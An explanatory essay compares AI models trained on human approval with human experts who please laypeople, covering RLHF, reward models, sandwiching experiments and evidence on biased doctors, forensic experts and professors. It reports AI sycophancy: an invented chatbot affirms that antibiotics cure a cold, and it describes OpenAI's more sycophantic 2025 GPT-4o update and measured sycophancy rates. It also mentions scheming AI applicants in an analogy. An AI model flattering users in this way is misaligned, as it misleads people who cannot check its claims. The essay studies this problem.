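# How AI models trained on approval differ from human experts who court lay approval

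## The comparison and the question it must answer

Human experts and AI models both answer questions for people who cannot check the answers, and both can learn to give the answer that pleases. For example, a woman with a heavy cold believes that an antibiotic will cure it. Her doctor knows that colds are viral and that antibiotics act on bacteria, but he has a full waiting room and remembers getting a bad review the last time he refused a prescription, so he tells her that an antibiotic should clear it up and prescribes one. She leaves satisfied, recovers within the week as she would have anyway, and credits the drug. The next winter she asks a chatbot whether an antibiotic would help, adding that antibiotics have always worked for her. The chatbot replies that she knows her own body and that an antibiotic should help again, and she clicks the thumbs-up button.

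People have dealt with doctors who please their patients for far longer than with chatbots that please their users, so it is natural to treat the doctors as evidence about the chatbots. The strength of that evidence depends on how the two differ. A *disanalogy* is a difference between two cases that affects a conclusion drawn from comparing them. The analogy *understates* the risk if models are more dangerous than the human case suggests, and *overstates* it if they are less dangerous.

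### Why lay approval can part from truth

*Lay approval* is a favourable judgment by people who cannot check the expert's claim. The patient's satisfaction is lay approval, but a second physician's satisfaction after reading her notes would not be. *Approval-seeking* is behaviour that raises approval whether or not it serves truth. The term does not imply a conscious aim, since the doctor may have half persuaded himself that the prescription was harmless, and the chatbot may have no aims at all.

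The more common word for the chatbot's behaviour is *sycophancy*, a model's tendency to affirm a user's view or conduct when accuracy or sound judgment would not support it. *Complacent, Not Sycophantic* (2026) objects that a sycophant flatters to gain an advantage, whereas a language model has no interests to advance, and proposes "complacent" instead. The warning about motives is fair, but the patient with the cold is just as misinformed whether or not the chatbot has a motive.

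Plato's *Gorgias* (trans. Lamb, 1925) contains an early version of the problem, also set in medicine. Socrates tells the ambitious Athenian Callicles that he aims his speeches at what is best for people, not at what they will enjoy. If anyone ever takes him to court, he expects to fare like a doctor prosecuted by a cook before a jury of children. The cook would tell the children that the doctor cuts, burns and starves them and makes them drink bitter things, while the cook gave them all the sweets they could eat. All of this would be true. The doctor's only true defence, that he did it for their health, would just set off an outcry, and Callicles agrees that the doctor would be at a loss for words.

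The children in this story are competent judges of taste and pain, but they cannot see the connection between the bitter medicine and their health, so they judge the treatment only by what they can feel. Earlier in the dialogue, Socrates imagines the same two men competing before boys over which of them understands food. He says the doctor would starve to death, so lay approval in that case determines who stays in the trade.

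Adults have more to go on than Plato's jury. The philosopher Alvin Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, asked what a novice can do when two experts contradict each other, a question that he traces to another of Plato's dialogues, the *Charmides*, where Socrates wonders whether anyone can tell a real doctor from a pretender. The novice by definition has no opinions on the subject that are worth relying on. *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a later reply, divides the possible strategies in two: the novice can try to settle the issue, or can try to judge how reliable the people giving testimony are. Goldman takes the second course and lists five kinds of evidence:

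- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rivals';
- agreement from other experts;
- appraisals of the experts by third parties, including formal credentials;
- signs of interest or bias;
- the experts' track records.

An expert who merely wants to look right can exploit most of these. Arguments rest largely on what Goldman calls esoteric statements, whose truth a novice cannot judge. A novice can still notice that one side answers every objection and the other does not, which is some evidence of knowledge. Quick, polished replies are poor evidence, since good debaters and well-coached witnesses give them too. The number of people who agree with an expert can also mislead. If a guru's followers repeat whatever he believes, a thousand of them add no evidence beyond his own word. Another expert's agreement counts only if that expert is more likely to agree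 when the claim is true than when it is false.

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because a statement can be esoteric at one time and easy for anyone to check later. Only someone who knows astronomy can say today whether there will be an eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to see for themselves. Likewise, a customer who knows nothing about engines can see that the car now starts. Lay approval stays close to the truth when laypeople can see the outcome soon and trace it to the advice. The patient with the cold saw that she got better but couldn't tell whether the advice was responsible, so she drew the wrong conclusions about the drug and the doctor. Lay judgment works tolerably for mechanics but badly for ailments that go away by themselves, which is why Goldman describes his conclusion as a cause for "neither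 elation nor gloom".

### How a model is made

The program behind a chatbot is a language model, a very large collection of numbers used to predict what follows a piece of text. A training procedure called *gradient descent* sets these numbers automatically, repeatedly adjusting them in the direction that improves the model's score. In *Why AI alignment could be hard with modern deep learning*, the AI risk researcher Ajeya Cotra describes training as giving the model an example of the task, scoring its attempt, nudging the model towards whatever would have scored higher, and repeating this millions or billions of times. The resulting model scores well, but its makers usually know little about how. The stages of training differ mainly in where the score comes from.

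In *pretraining*, the first stage, the model learns to predict text. Developers train it on a vast body of writing, and its score depends on how closely its guesses match what the writers put next. No one approves or disapproves of its guesses. The writing includes medical textbooks and forum posts by people who are convinced that antibiotics help with a cold, and a pretrained model can continue either.

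*Post-training* is later training on examples, ratings or automatic checks, and it shapes how the model answers. It also accounts for a growing share of recent progress in what models can do, according to Heise's *AI Safety Report 2026*, a news account of the international expert assessment of the same name. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the usual order. The company starts with supervised training, in which the new model learns to imitate ideal responses written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes its own answers, some signal scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely and low-scoring ones less so.

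Reinforcement learning needs far more scores than people could supply one at a time. Developers therefore collect preference comparisons, in which a rater sees two or more answers to the same request and marks the best one. The raters are typically crowd-workers (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023, *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*), though some developers also use another AI model's judgments. A *reward model* learns from these choices to predict which answer human raters would prefer, and its predictions replace the raters' judgments for the rest of the training. This post-training method, which raises the scores predicted from human preferences, is called *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, or RLHF. It trains a model on predictions of what raters would like, which are one step further from the truth than the raters' own judgments.

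A *verifiable reward* is a training score that a check computes without relying on anyone's opinion. The check might run the model's code against a unit test (a small program that confirms whether the code gives the right output) or compare the model's answer to a mathematics problem with the known one. A wrong answer gets no reward, even if the model words it kindly. Such checks are easy to build for arithmetic and programming but hard to build for how to talk to a worried patient.

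An *evaluator signal* is any score that developers use in post-training, whether it comes from a layperson, a specialist, another model or an automatic test. Commercial systems combine several. OpenAI lists correctness, helpfulness, safety, agreement with its written rules of conduct, and whether users like the answers. In April 2025 it released a GPT-4o update that added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, and the updated model was noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI's early assessment was that this and other changes had together weakened the main signal, which had held sycophancy in check. Because several things changed at once, the clicks' contribution can't be determined from this episode, but it is clear that OpenAI has used lay approval directly to train a widely used model.

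### The analogy as an argument

Written out, the reasoning from the doctor to the chatbot has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Experts whom laypeople judge drift towards pleasing them.
2. Laypeople judge some AI models during training.
3. So those models will drift in the same way and to a similar degree.

The first premise is a claim about people, and it needs evidence from medicine and other trades. The second is true of some models and some parts of their training, as the crowd-workers and the thumbs-up clicks show. The conclusion makes two claims of different strength. The claim that models will drift in the same *direction* as people follows fairly easily if raters reward agreement. Sharma and colleagues found that the preferences they analysed did favour answers matching the user's beliefs, though they also favoured truthful ones. The claim that models will drift to a similar *degree*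 also assumes that whatever determines the size of the drift in people affects models about as strongly, and neither premise establishes this. A doctor who wants good reviews is also restrained by his training, his licence and his conscience, whereas a model is trained differently and has different restraints. Both premises could therefore be true and the conclusion still wrong, because models could drift much more or much less than people do.

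Writers on AI risk often use comparisons of this kind, but they disagree about what follows from them. Cotra asks the reader to imagine an eight-year-old who inherits a trillion-dollar company and must hire an adult to run it, with no trusted grown-up to help and no way to check references. The applicants include "saints", who want to serve the child's long-term interests, "sycophants", who will do whatever makes the child happy in the short term, and "schemers", who have plans of their own. All three can do well in an interview designed by an eight-year-old, so the child is in much the same position as Plato's jury. Cotra calls the analogy imperfect and reports that more optimistic researchers find it too anthropomorphic. *High-level hopes for AI alignment*, a later post on the same site, still uses it to recap the problem before discussing possible solutions.

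The alignment researcher John Wentworth chose a more ordinary pair, a business owner who knows roughly what a contract should achieve but knows no law, and a lawyer who knows the law but not what the owner wants. Wentworth expects them to produce a worse contract than an owner with legal training would, and he points out that people have had centuries to solve this problem. Even if the lawyer flatters no one, the contract comes out worse because neither party can fully check the other's half of it. Wentworth infers that a project that measures its success only by human feedback will produce work that looks good but isn't. Another participant in the same discussion replied that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it. A model would probably struggle to pass off a false recipe for a room-temperature superconductor, for example, because someone can make the material and test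 it. Who is right depends on how many important questions resemble the superconductor rather than the cold.

The blogger yondonfu reads the same comparison more hopefully in *Supervising unreliable experts*, observing that firms have always depended on fallible specialists whom their managers could not fully follow. Firms cope through reporting lines, peer review, exercises in which one team attacks another's plan, and reviews after the event, and managers learn enough along the way to ask better questions. The outlook for AI oversight is tolerable if the right human model is a large company, but dreadful if it is a child with an inheritance. These arguments depend heavily on the choice of human case, which is a reason to examine the similarities one at a time.

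Researchers have turned the comparison into an experiment called *sandwiching*, which Cotra proposed in 2021. It uses a model that is more capable at some task than ordinary people but less capable than experts. The non-experts try to make the model perform the task reliably, without help from the experts or anything they have written. The experts only grade the result at the end. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) illustrates the idea with the question of whether a group of non-clinicians could get a model to give only appropriate medical advice without consulting a clinician or the medical literature.

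Their own first test was simpler. Participants could talk to the model but not retrain it, and answer keys replaced the experts. The tasks were specialised exam questions and questions about a story of some 5,000 words, with five minutes to answer. With the model's help, people scored about 10 percentage points higher than the model did alone, and up to 36 points higher than they did unaided. The experiment was small, with five participants per task and 100 questions, and one participant in each group was left out for doing too well without help. The model is also long out of date. The experiment tests what people can do when they lack knowledge, but it leaves out the attraction of a pleasing answer, because these participants wanted the right answer, whatever it was, whereas the patient with the cold hoped to hear something in particular.

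### Four components of risk and five checks

"Risk" in this comparison covers four quantities: how often the answer people approve of differs from the true one, how far the doctor or model follows approval when it does, how likely someone is to catch the error, and how many people the error reaches. A difference between doctors and models may raise one of these while lowering another.

Whether a chatbot does more harm than doctors by flattering people can depend on whether it is compared with one doctor or with all the doctors it replaces, as some invented figures show. Suppose a doctor answers 1,000 questions, and the pleasing answer is false in 100 of them. He gives the pleasing answer in 30 of those cases, and a pharmacist or colleague catches 10 of the errors, which leaves 20 patients with a false answer. Now suppose a chatbot answers a million questions of the same mix, gives the false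 but pleasing answer half as often as the doctor, and has its errors caught at the same rate. It leaves 10,000 people with a false answer, which is 500 times as many as the one doctor but half as many as the thousand doctors who would otherwise have answered the questions. Anyone who claims that chatbots are more or less dangerous flatterers than doctors has to say which comparison they mean.

Published measurements often combine the components. In May 2026 the programmer Simon Willison quoted Anthropic figures that put the rate of sycophancy in its Claude models at 9% of conversations in which people asked for personal guidance, but 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships. Such a rate depends on both how often users wanted unwarranted approval and how often the model gave it, so the rate for spirituality could be high because users wanted approval more often,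 because the model gave it more readily, or both. It also doesn't measure how many users later found out. The components are also not independent, since a fault that reaches millions of people at once is more likely to be noticed than one doctor's habit.

Five checks, done in this order, can reveal differences between the models and the experts that change one or more of these quantities. For each difference, the question is whether it makes the analogy understate or overstate the risk.

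1. Who judged the learner during training. Senior doctors examine a junior one before patients' opinions count for much, while a model's raters may be laypeople from the beginning. A judge who knows the subject leaves fewer cases in which approval and truth part.
2. Whether approval changes beliefs or only statements. A doctor who flatters a patient but still knows better can give a colleague the right answer, and this affects how likely the error is to come to light.
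3. How strongly approval selects. An occasional bad review and a score on every practice answer may press with very different force, which alters how far the expert follows approval.
4. What pulls towards the truth. Conscience and fear of peers can hold a doctor back, and verifiable rewards may do something similar for a model. These too affect how far each follows approval.
5. Who can correct the result. Colleagues, regulators, developers and users differ in what they can see and what they can change, and on them depend both the chance of catching an error and the number of people it reaches first.

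## What lay judgment does to human experts

The doctor who prescribed an antibiotic for a cold is an invented example, and a single case could not show how far experts in general drift when laypeople judge them. Anyone who claims that AI models are better or worse than people in this respect needs an estimate of that drift.

Lay approval can change the advice that people hear in two ways. In *selection*, the audience picks experts who already say what it likes. Suppose that three of the ten doctors in a town believe that antibiotics help with colds. If patients who want antibiotics move to those three, more people in the town will get them, although no doctor has changed his mind or said anything he doubts. In *bending*, an expert changes what he says to suit the audience. A researcher who sees only that popular doctors prescribe more antibiotics can't tell which has happened. To isolate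 bending, researchers have to give similar experts the same question and change only the audience.

### Why an audience that wants the truth rewards agreement

Experts can have a reason to tell people what they already believe even when those people, unlike the patient with the cold, have no wish to hear it. The economists Gentzkow and Shapiro showed this for newspapers in *Media Bias and Reputation* (2005), which Chicago Booth's *Spin Cycle* summarizes in plain language. A reader who can't check a news story judges the newspaper partly by how plausible the story sounds, and a story sounds plausible when it fits what she already believes. A newspaper that wants a reputation for accuracy therefore has a reason to slant its reports towards its readers' beliefs.

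In an invented example, a patient is 80% sure that a treatment works. She thinks that half of all experts are good, meaning always right, and that the other half guess by tossing a coin. In 100 consultations, she would expect 50 good experts, of whom 40 say the treatment works and 10 say it fails, and 50 guessers, of whom 25 give each answer. An expert who says the treatment works therefore rises in her estimate from a 50% chance of being good to about 62% (40 of 65), while one who says it fails drops to about 29% (10 of 35).

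The patient has made no mistake. She wants the truth and has weighed the evidence correctly, given what she believes. All the same, a good expert who knows that the treatment fails will damage his reputation by saying so and improve it by lying. Things change if she finds out later what the treatment did:

| What the patient learns afterwards | Chance that the expert is good if he said "it works" | Chance that the expert is good if he said "it fails" |
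|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 62% | 29% |
| The treatment worked | 67% | 0% |
| The treatment failed | 0% | 67% |

Let *v* be the chance that she learns the outcome before she judges him. If he knows that the treatment fails, her estimate of him averages 67*v* + 29(1 − *v*) per cent when he tells the truth and 62(1 − *v*) per cent when he gives the pleasing answer. An expert who cares only about his reputation therefore does better to tell the truth only when *v* is above about one third.

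By the same logic, Gentzkow and Shapiro expect less bias in the news when the audience receives independent evidence about what happened. They also predict more bias in stories whose outcomes stay unknown for some time, according to *Jesse Shapiro on media bias* (2006), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution. Competition between independently owned outlets can also reduce the bias. In their model, the bias can leave everyone in the market worse off, so its persistence does not prove that anyone benefits.

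The patient in the example takes experts at their word, so agreeing with her improves an expert's standing more than it would with a warier audience. Suppose she knew instead that guessers prefer the pleasing answer and give it 80% of the time. Then 40 of the 50 guessers would agree with her and 10 would disagree, the same split as among the good experts, so neither answer would change her opinion of the expert who gave it.

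Letting the audience see the outcome is not always enough to make an expert report truthfully. In *Reputational cheap talk*, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2006) analysed an expert whose listeners compare his report with what later happens, and found that he typically still does not want to report truthfully what he observed. ("Cheap talk" is the economists' term for statements that cost nothing to make.)

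Fallible experts who want lay approval may withhold evidence. Suppose a treatment has an 80% chance of working, and an expert's test, which is right 70% of the time, indicates that it fails. The treatment still has a 63% chance of working. The expert will probably look wrong if he announces the test result, so he says that the treatment works and keeps the result to himself. His answer is more likely to be right than wrong, but the patient remains 80% sure when she should be only 63% sure. If three experts ran such tests independently and all three indicated failure, the chance that the treatment works would fall to 24%, but each expert, knowing only his own result, would still tell her that it works.

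*Professional Advice* (Ottaviani and Sørensen, 1999) finds that an expert in this position can credibly convey the direction of his information but not its strength. Listeners can't distinguish his "probably" from his "almost certainly", and they are slow to learn how good he is.

Meloso, Nunnari and Ottaviani, in *Looking into Crystal Balls*, tested the theory in a laboratory experiment in which some participants reported on an uncertain event and others judged how well informed the reporters were. As the theory predicts, people reported more truthfully when the event was more uncertain, since no single answer was safe. They also reported more truthfully when the judges assumed that everyone was telling the truth. A judge who expects everyone to play safe learns little from a safe answer, so giving one barely lowers the judge's opinion of the reporter even when it turns out wrong. Other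 behaviour in the experiment departed from standard theory, so the model is a better guide to the direction of the pressure than to its size.

Outside the laboratory, newspapers seem to follow their readers. Marginal Revolution's *Is “media bias” just good business?* (2006) describes a second study by Gentzkow and Shapiro, who counted how often American dailies used politically loaded phrases, such as "personal accounts" for the privatisation of social security. They measured each paper's slant by comparing its vocabulary with that of partisan politicians, then compared the slant with campaign contributions from the zip codes the paper served. The slant followed readers' demand. This fits the reputation model, but it also fits a simpler explanation, that readers enjoy agreement and pay for it.

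### When ratings reward the wrong result

Universities often use students' ratings of their professors in decisions on promotion and tenure. The ratings are hard to compare with teaching quality, because good students may seek out good professors and lenient professors may raise their ratings by giving high marks. Carrell and West (2010), in *Does Professor Quality Matter?*, avoided both problems by using records from the US Air Force Academy, which assigned students to professors at random. Everyone who taught a course used the same syllabus and exams, and the mathematics professors marked exams jointly, each marking one question for all the students. Students also had to take later courses that built on the first, such as Calculus II and aeronautics.

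The records covered 10,534 students who attended between 2000 and 2007. Carrell and West estimated how much each professor of introductory calculus improved his students' results in his own course and in the later ones. Professors differed only modestly on either measure. A professor one standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) above average raised results in his own course by 0.05 standard deviations, or about 0.6% of the final points.

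Carrell and West ranked the professors by their students' ratings and by their students' results. The rank correlation, which runs from −1 to 1 with 0 meaning no relation, was 0.36 between ratings and results in the professor's own course, and −0.31 between ratings and results in later courses. The professor whose students did worst in later courses came sixth in the ratings.

The students were partly right, since the professors they rated highly had helped them do well on the current exam, but they had no way to see how they would do a year later under someone else. This is the reverse of Goldman's point about track records, because a result that appears late, in another teacher's course, is very hard to trace back to the first teacher.

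Carrell and West could only speculate about why the two results diverged. All the professors had the exam in advance, and less experienced ones may have stuck closely to what it tested while senior colleagues taught more broadly. Students of professors who taught to the test may have learned to study less. Students who got a disappointing mark may have worked harder afterwards.

Random assignment makes this strong evidence about what the ratings rewarded. It shows that professors were under pressure to teach for ratings, but not that any of them changed their teaching in response. The negative relation is also less secure than the positive one. It appeared in all six of the rating questions that Carrell and West reported, but was only weakly statistically significant in three. Their basic estimate of the correlation between the two kinds of teaching skill was negative but too imprecise to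 distinguish from zero. In a 2008 version that covered more subjects, they called the ratings only "poor predictors" of later achievement. The cautious conclusion is that high ratings didn't indicate lasting learning and may have indicated less of it.

### Whom clients and audiences choose

Selection works both ways, since experts also choose their clients. In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire their own specialists. In *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?*, Neal (2016) asked forensic psychologists (who assess defendants and offenders for legal cases) whether they would work on death penalty cases for the prosecution, the defence or the court. She analysed the answers of 206 who practised where the death penalty existed. 68% said they would work for any of the three, and 20% would refuse them all. 9% would refuse only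 the prosecution, while no one would refuse only the defence.

In Neal's survey, psychologists who would refuse to work for the prosecution but not the defense averaged 2.0 on a nine-point scale of support for capital punishment, while those who would work for anyone averaged 3.3. Some of the gap between the experts who testify for the two sides must therefore exist before any lawyer has spoken to them. Most respondents were open to either side, so lawyers still have plenty of room to choose among them. Neal measured stated willingness rather than actual cases, and 206 of the 962 psychologists she mailed the survey to responded.

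Television gives a lay audience far more power to choose. Korownyk and colleagues (2014) examined *The Dr. Oz Show* and *The Doctors*, two American medical talk shows featuring physicians. The researchers drew 40 episodes of each at random from early 2013, listed every recommendation, and picked 80 per show for experienced reviewers to check against published research. The standard was low, since a single case study counted as support.

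The reviewers found evidence supporting 46% of the recommendations on *The Dr. Oz Show* and 63% of those on *The Doctors*. Evidence contradicted 15% and 14%, respectively, and they found none for or against the rest. When they counted only evidence that was at least somewhat believable, the supported shares fell to 33% and 53%. The programmes mentioned possible conflicts of interest for fewer than one recommendation in 200.

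These figures describe the advice given on successful shows, but don't explain why the doctors gave it. Producers may have chosen doctors who already held unusual views, or the doctors may have changed their advice to suit audiences after they became famous. A sample from a few months can't show which happened. The study also had no comparison group of ordinary doctors. MinnPost's *Study* (2014) noted that nobody is sure how much everyday medicine is based on evidence, though one older review put the share at about 78%. That review used different methods, so its figure isn't directly comparable.

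Columbia Journalism Review also questioned whether published evidence is the best way to judge the value of a television programme's advice. *Half of Dr. Oz's medical advice is baseless, study says*, in The Day, reports that the researchers conceded they had trouble separating what a host said from what he implied, and that some advice, such as the tip to sneeze into one's elbow, was too general to look up. In *TV medical advice not always backed by evidence*, Nelson (2015) interviewed the study's senior author, who rejected the idea that the researchers had called the doctors charlatans.

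Social media allows a rough comparison between trained and untrained advisers who court similar audiences. In *Acute Knee Injury-Related TikTok Videos Are Frequently Inaccurate* (2025), physicians gave medical recommendations in 17.5% of their videos and other creators in 35.2%. Physicians may have held back because they knew what they couldn't judge without an examination, or because they feared liability. These figures don't show whether the physicians' advice was better.

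Fame may select for confidence as well as for pleasing content. For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), the psychologist Philip Tetlock collected probability forecasts over roughly two decades from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. Those the media consulted most tended to be more overconfident than their lesser-known colleagues. Tetlock connected this with a habit of explaining many events through one big idea, which helps experts give crisp interviews but makes their forecasts less accurate.

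The experts gave Tetlock their forecasts for research, not on air, so tailoring statements to an audience is unlikely to explain his results. A more plausible explanation is that the media selected experts who were already confident, although years of public appearances could also have made some experts more confident. The correlation doesn't show whether the confidence or the fame came first. Tetlock also asked difficult questions about an uncertain future, so we can't infer much from his findings about how reliable famous experts are on matters their field has settled.

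### The same case file for two employers

To tell whether experts bend their opinions to suit clients or clients select experts who already agree with them, a researcher must stop the two from choosing each other. Murrie, Boccaccini and colleagues (2013), in *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?*, did this by deceiving 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists. The experts attended a free workshop on two tools for assessing sex offenders and agreed to do some paid scoring in return. About three weeks later they met a lawyer, who told half of them he worked for the prosecution and the other half he worked for the defence. He spent 15 minutes explaining the case from that side's perspective. According to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013), he also hinted at more work if this job went well.

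Everyone then scored the same offenders from the same files. One of the tools was the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised, which gives up to 40 points for traits such as glibness and superficial charm. In all three main cases, the experts who thought they were working for the prosecution gave scores that averaged about three points higher than those from experts who thought they were working for the defence. Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court* reports that the researchers also paired every prosecution expert with every defence expert, as a jury might see them. The prosecution's expert scored the offender more than six points higher in 29% of these pairs. Ordinary measurement error should produce such a gap in fewer than 3%.

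The largest effect was 0.85 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, a randomly chosen prosecution expert would give a higher score than a randomly chosen defense expert about 73% of the time, compared with 50% if the employer made no difference. This is a substantial effect for a short talk and a few hundred dollars. But the two groups' scores overlapped a great deal, and the Association for Psychological Science's *Forensic Experts May Be Biased By the Side That Retains Them* quotes Murrie's caution that not every expert showed biased scoring.

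Random assignment rules out selection, since neither the lawyer nor the expert chose the other. But it doesn't show which group's scores shifted, because every expert believed they were working for one side or the other. The three points measure how far apart the groups were, not how far either was from an accurate score. The experiment also can't show whether the experts skewed their scores knowingly or had persuaded themselves that the scores were right. When Murrie and Boccaccini later sent them their results, most blamed someone else. Public employees thought private practitioners would be the vulnerable ones, and older experts suspected younger ones.

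The lawyer is an imperfect stand-in for a lay audience. He wants a particular conclusion and can offer more work to an expert who provides it, while a patient usually has a weaker preference and less to offer. But experts in court expect an opponent to cross-examine them, and a doctor who pleases a patient in a private consultation usually expects no such challenge. The effect of a lay audience could therefore be smaller or larger than the one Murrie and colleagues found.

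Evidence from practising experts supports the same conclusion but can't isolate the cause. *Static-99R Reporting Practices in Sexually Violent Predator Cases* (Chevalier, Boccaccini and colleagues, 2015) surveyed 109 evaluators and found that they reported the same kind of risk score differently depending on which side they usually worked for. The evaluators may have adapted to their clients, or the clients may have chosen experts whose habits already suited them.

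### How far trained experts bend, and where they resist

The size of the effect depends on how much room for judgment the task leaves. Murrie and colleagues' second tool, the Static-99R, scores offenders mostly on matters of record, such as age and past convictions. On this tool, the gap between the two groups was statistically significant in only one of the four cases. The experts, the lawyer and the fee were the same for both tools, so the difference in results probably comes from the scoring rules, which leave experts more discretion in rating whether an offender is "superficially charming" than in recording the offender's age.

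Clear evidence also seems to make experts less likely to favour their own side. Otzipka and Volbert (2026), in *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony*, review earlier work on allegations of child sexual abuse in which experts showed this bias mainly when the evidence was ambiguous. They also report that attempts to reproduce the bias have had mixed results. In one set of experiments, a letter from the defence or the prosecution swayed people playing experts, but similar letters made no difference in another set.

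Otzipka and Volbert's own experiment helps to explain how both could happen. They gave 159 psychologists and psychology students a case summary and told each one that the defence, the victim's side or the court had hired them. Ratings of the allegation's credibility did not differ significantly between the groups, but participants hired by the defence gave more emphasis to evidence against the statement than those hired by the victim's side. A study that measured only the ratings would have missed this difference. More than half of the participants were students and no one's career was at stake, so practising experts may behave differently. The sample was also too small to detect a minor effect on the ratings.

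Telling experts to reason carefully has had little effect. In one study, half of the participants used a structured method to compare each piece of evidence with several competing explanations, but it did not significantly change their ratings or emphasis. Earlier attempts that asked people to consider the opposite view, or offered them alternative scenarios, also had little or no effect. Trained experts have stayed steady mostly because of external constraints: a rule that fixes the score, evidence that allows only one interpretation, or an outcome the client will soon see.

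On the best available evidence, therefore, human experts bend their judgments moderately, and how much they bend depends on the task. When a task leaves room for judgment, a modest incentive can open a gap of up to 0.85 standard deviations between experts with opposing clients. The gap shrinks, and may vanish, when rules or clear evidence settle the answer. None of these experiments measured how often an expert pleases laypeople by telling them something the expert knows is false. Doctors who prescribe under pressure from patients are a closer case. Tests of whether models bend more than people should start with questions that leave human experts room to bend, because a model that tells users what they want to hear about a settled fact has already gone further than most of the experts in these studies.

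## First check: who judged the learner during training

The psychologists and psychiatrists who scored offenders differently for the prosecution and the defence had all qualified before a lawyer offered them work. Other specialists had taught and examined them. One argument for treating AI models as more dangerous is that they have no such training. Doctors learn medicine from other doctors before they treat the public, whereas a model learns what counts as a good answer from its raters. But some doctors in history were judged mainly by their patients, and models learn a great deal from sources other than raters, so the argument needs checking stage by stage.

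### Listing the judges

The first step in comparing a doctor with a chatbot is to list each stage at which either of them learned something, and who or what judged their performance at that stage. The second is to determine whether that judge could tell a true answer from one that only looked true. Judges can do this if they know the subject, as a professor of medicine does, or can see how things turn out, as a mechanic's customer can.

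It also helps to ask where the judge's standards came from. A reward model that scores a million answers about antibiotics only extrapolates from its raters' choices, so the list of judges should include the raters as well as the model. Likewise, a senior doctor who lives on fees from wealthy patients may pass those patients' preferences on to his students.

| Stage of learning | Judge | Could the judge tell truth from appearance? |
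|---|---|---|
| Doctor: medical school | Teachers and examiners | Usually, where medicine has a settled answer |
| Doctor: supervised hospital practice | Senior doctors | Often, since they can examine the patient themselves |
| Doctor: licensing | A board controlled by the profession | Yes, for minimum competence |
| Doctor: independent practice | Patients, and colleagues who share cases | Patients seldom; colleagues often, if they see the case |
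| Model: pretraining | The next words of existing text | No, since only the match counts |
| Model: supervised examples | Whoever wrote or chose the examples | As well as those people or models could |
| Model: preference comparisons | Crowd-workers or specialists, through a reward model | Only where raters know the subject or can check |
| Model: written rules | Another model | As well as its own training allows |
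| Model: verifiable rewards | A test or an answer key | Yes, for whatever the test covers |
| Model: choice of version to release | Testers and trial users | Seldom, for specialised claims |

The last row is easy to overlook because it involves no training. But *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that OpenAI launched its GPT-4o update in 2025 because of favourable results from trial users, even though some testers had found the model slightly off.

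### Doctors who depend on patients and doctors who depend on colleagues

The doctor's half of the table follows the American system of the 1960s, as the sociologist Eliot Freidson described it in his encyclopedia article *Medical Personnel*. After college, a student spent four years in medical school and a fifth year practising under supervision in an accredited teaching hospital. Specialists trained for longer. The state then gave licensed doctors a near-monopoly on prescribing drugs and admitting patients to hospital. Patients had little say in how doctors were trained or in the powers they were given.

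The students' judges were qualified, but they didn't always reward what research had established. Freidson recounts a study at the University of Kansas in which students learned to value first-hand experience with patients more than textbooks, and even more than scientifically verified knowledge. Only someone who cited more experience could counter an argument from experience. An older doctor could have won an argument for treating colds with antibiotics by citing hundreds of patients who recovered after taking them, even though colds clear up without antibiotics.

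Freidson distinguishes qualified doctors mainly by where their patients come from. In *client-dependent* practice, a doctor survives by attracting patients directly. These patients judge by lay standards whether they need him and whether he did well, and his colleagues rarely see his work. In *colleague-dependent* practice, other doctors send the patients. Pathologists and radiologists work this way, and they have little need for bedside manner. The doctor who prescribed the antibiotic is close to the client-dependent end. If he had sent a throat swab to a laboratory, the microbiologist would have reported to him rather than to the patient, and would have had no reason to find the bacteria the patient was hoping for.

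Only quacks are wholly client-dependent, because licensed doctors must also satisfy the profession, which controls the medical schools and licensing boards. In *Patients' Views of Medical Practice*, a study of families in the Bronx, Freidson borrows another sociologist's definition of the quack as someone who can "please his customers but not his colleagues". This definition is about whom the quack must satisfy and doesn't specify how much he knows.

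The Bronx patients wanted doctors to be competent and to take a personal interest in them. They questioned doctors' interest far more often than their competence, which most of them took for granted, as one would expect of people who can see whether a doctor listens but can't check his diagnosis. Many belonged to a prepaid medical group whose doctors could see one another's work. They thought the group practised better medicine than doctors working alone, but that solo doctors were nicer. Some also paid to see outside doctors, and a patient was likely to do so if she knew of one who would go along with her own idea of what was wrong.

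Freidson saw a dilemma in this. The arrangement that gives colleagues the most control over quality is also the most likely to disappoint patients, who can then go elsewhere. Patients were sometimes right to leave. Some early Chicago doctors advertised "No Calomel" on their signs, promising to spare people an unpopular purge that contained mercury and was toxic.

Two of Freidson's findings weaken the idea that being judged by qualified people in training protects doctors from their lay audience's influence for life. The few studies he knew of had found at best a very weak link between medical education and later performance, and he thought the way doctors organised their practices mattered more. He called this evidence scanty and poor, and it is now some sixty years old. He also found that doctors seldom corrected one another. In a large group practice he studied, they mostly kept their complaints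 about colleagues to themselves. The usual sanction was to stop working with a bad doctor, who could then find a circle with lower standards. The people who judged a doctor in training may therefore influence his later work less than the length of that training suggests.

### When wealthy patients shaped medical theory

Eighteenth-century physicians are a counterexample to the claim that human experts are judged during training by people other than their audience. Many had a university education, but their living depended on rich patients. In *Medical Knowledge and the Patronage System in 18th Century England* (1974), Jewson argued that these patients influenced medical theory as well as what physicians told them at the bedside.

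Jewson argues that physicians competed for customers without strict academic or professional controls. A patient who found one physician unconvincing could summon another, so physicians had to explain the illness in terms that the patient accepted. Their theories treated what the patient felt as the disease, and they favoured drastic remedies whose effects a patient could notice. They also had to stand out from their rivals, and one way was to offer a fashionable new theory. Medical systems therefore multiplied and often contradicted one another. Jewson adds that the same arrangement prevented physicians from forming a scientific community, so they had no shared means of finding out which systems were wrong.

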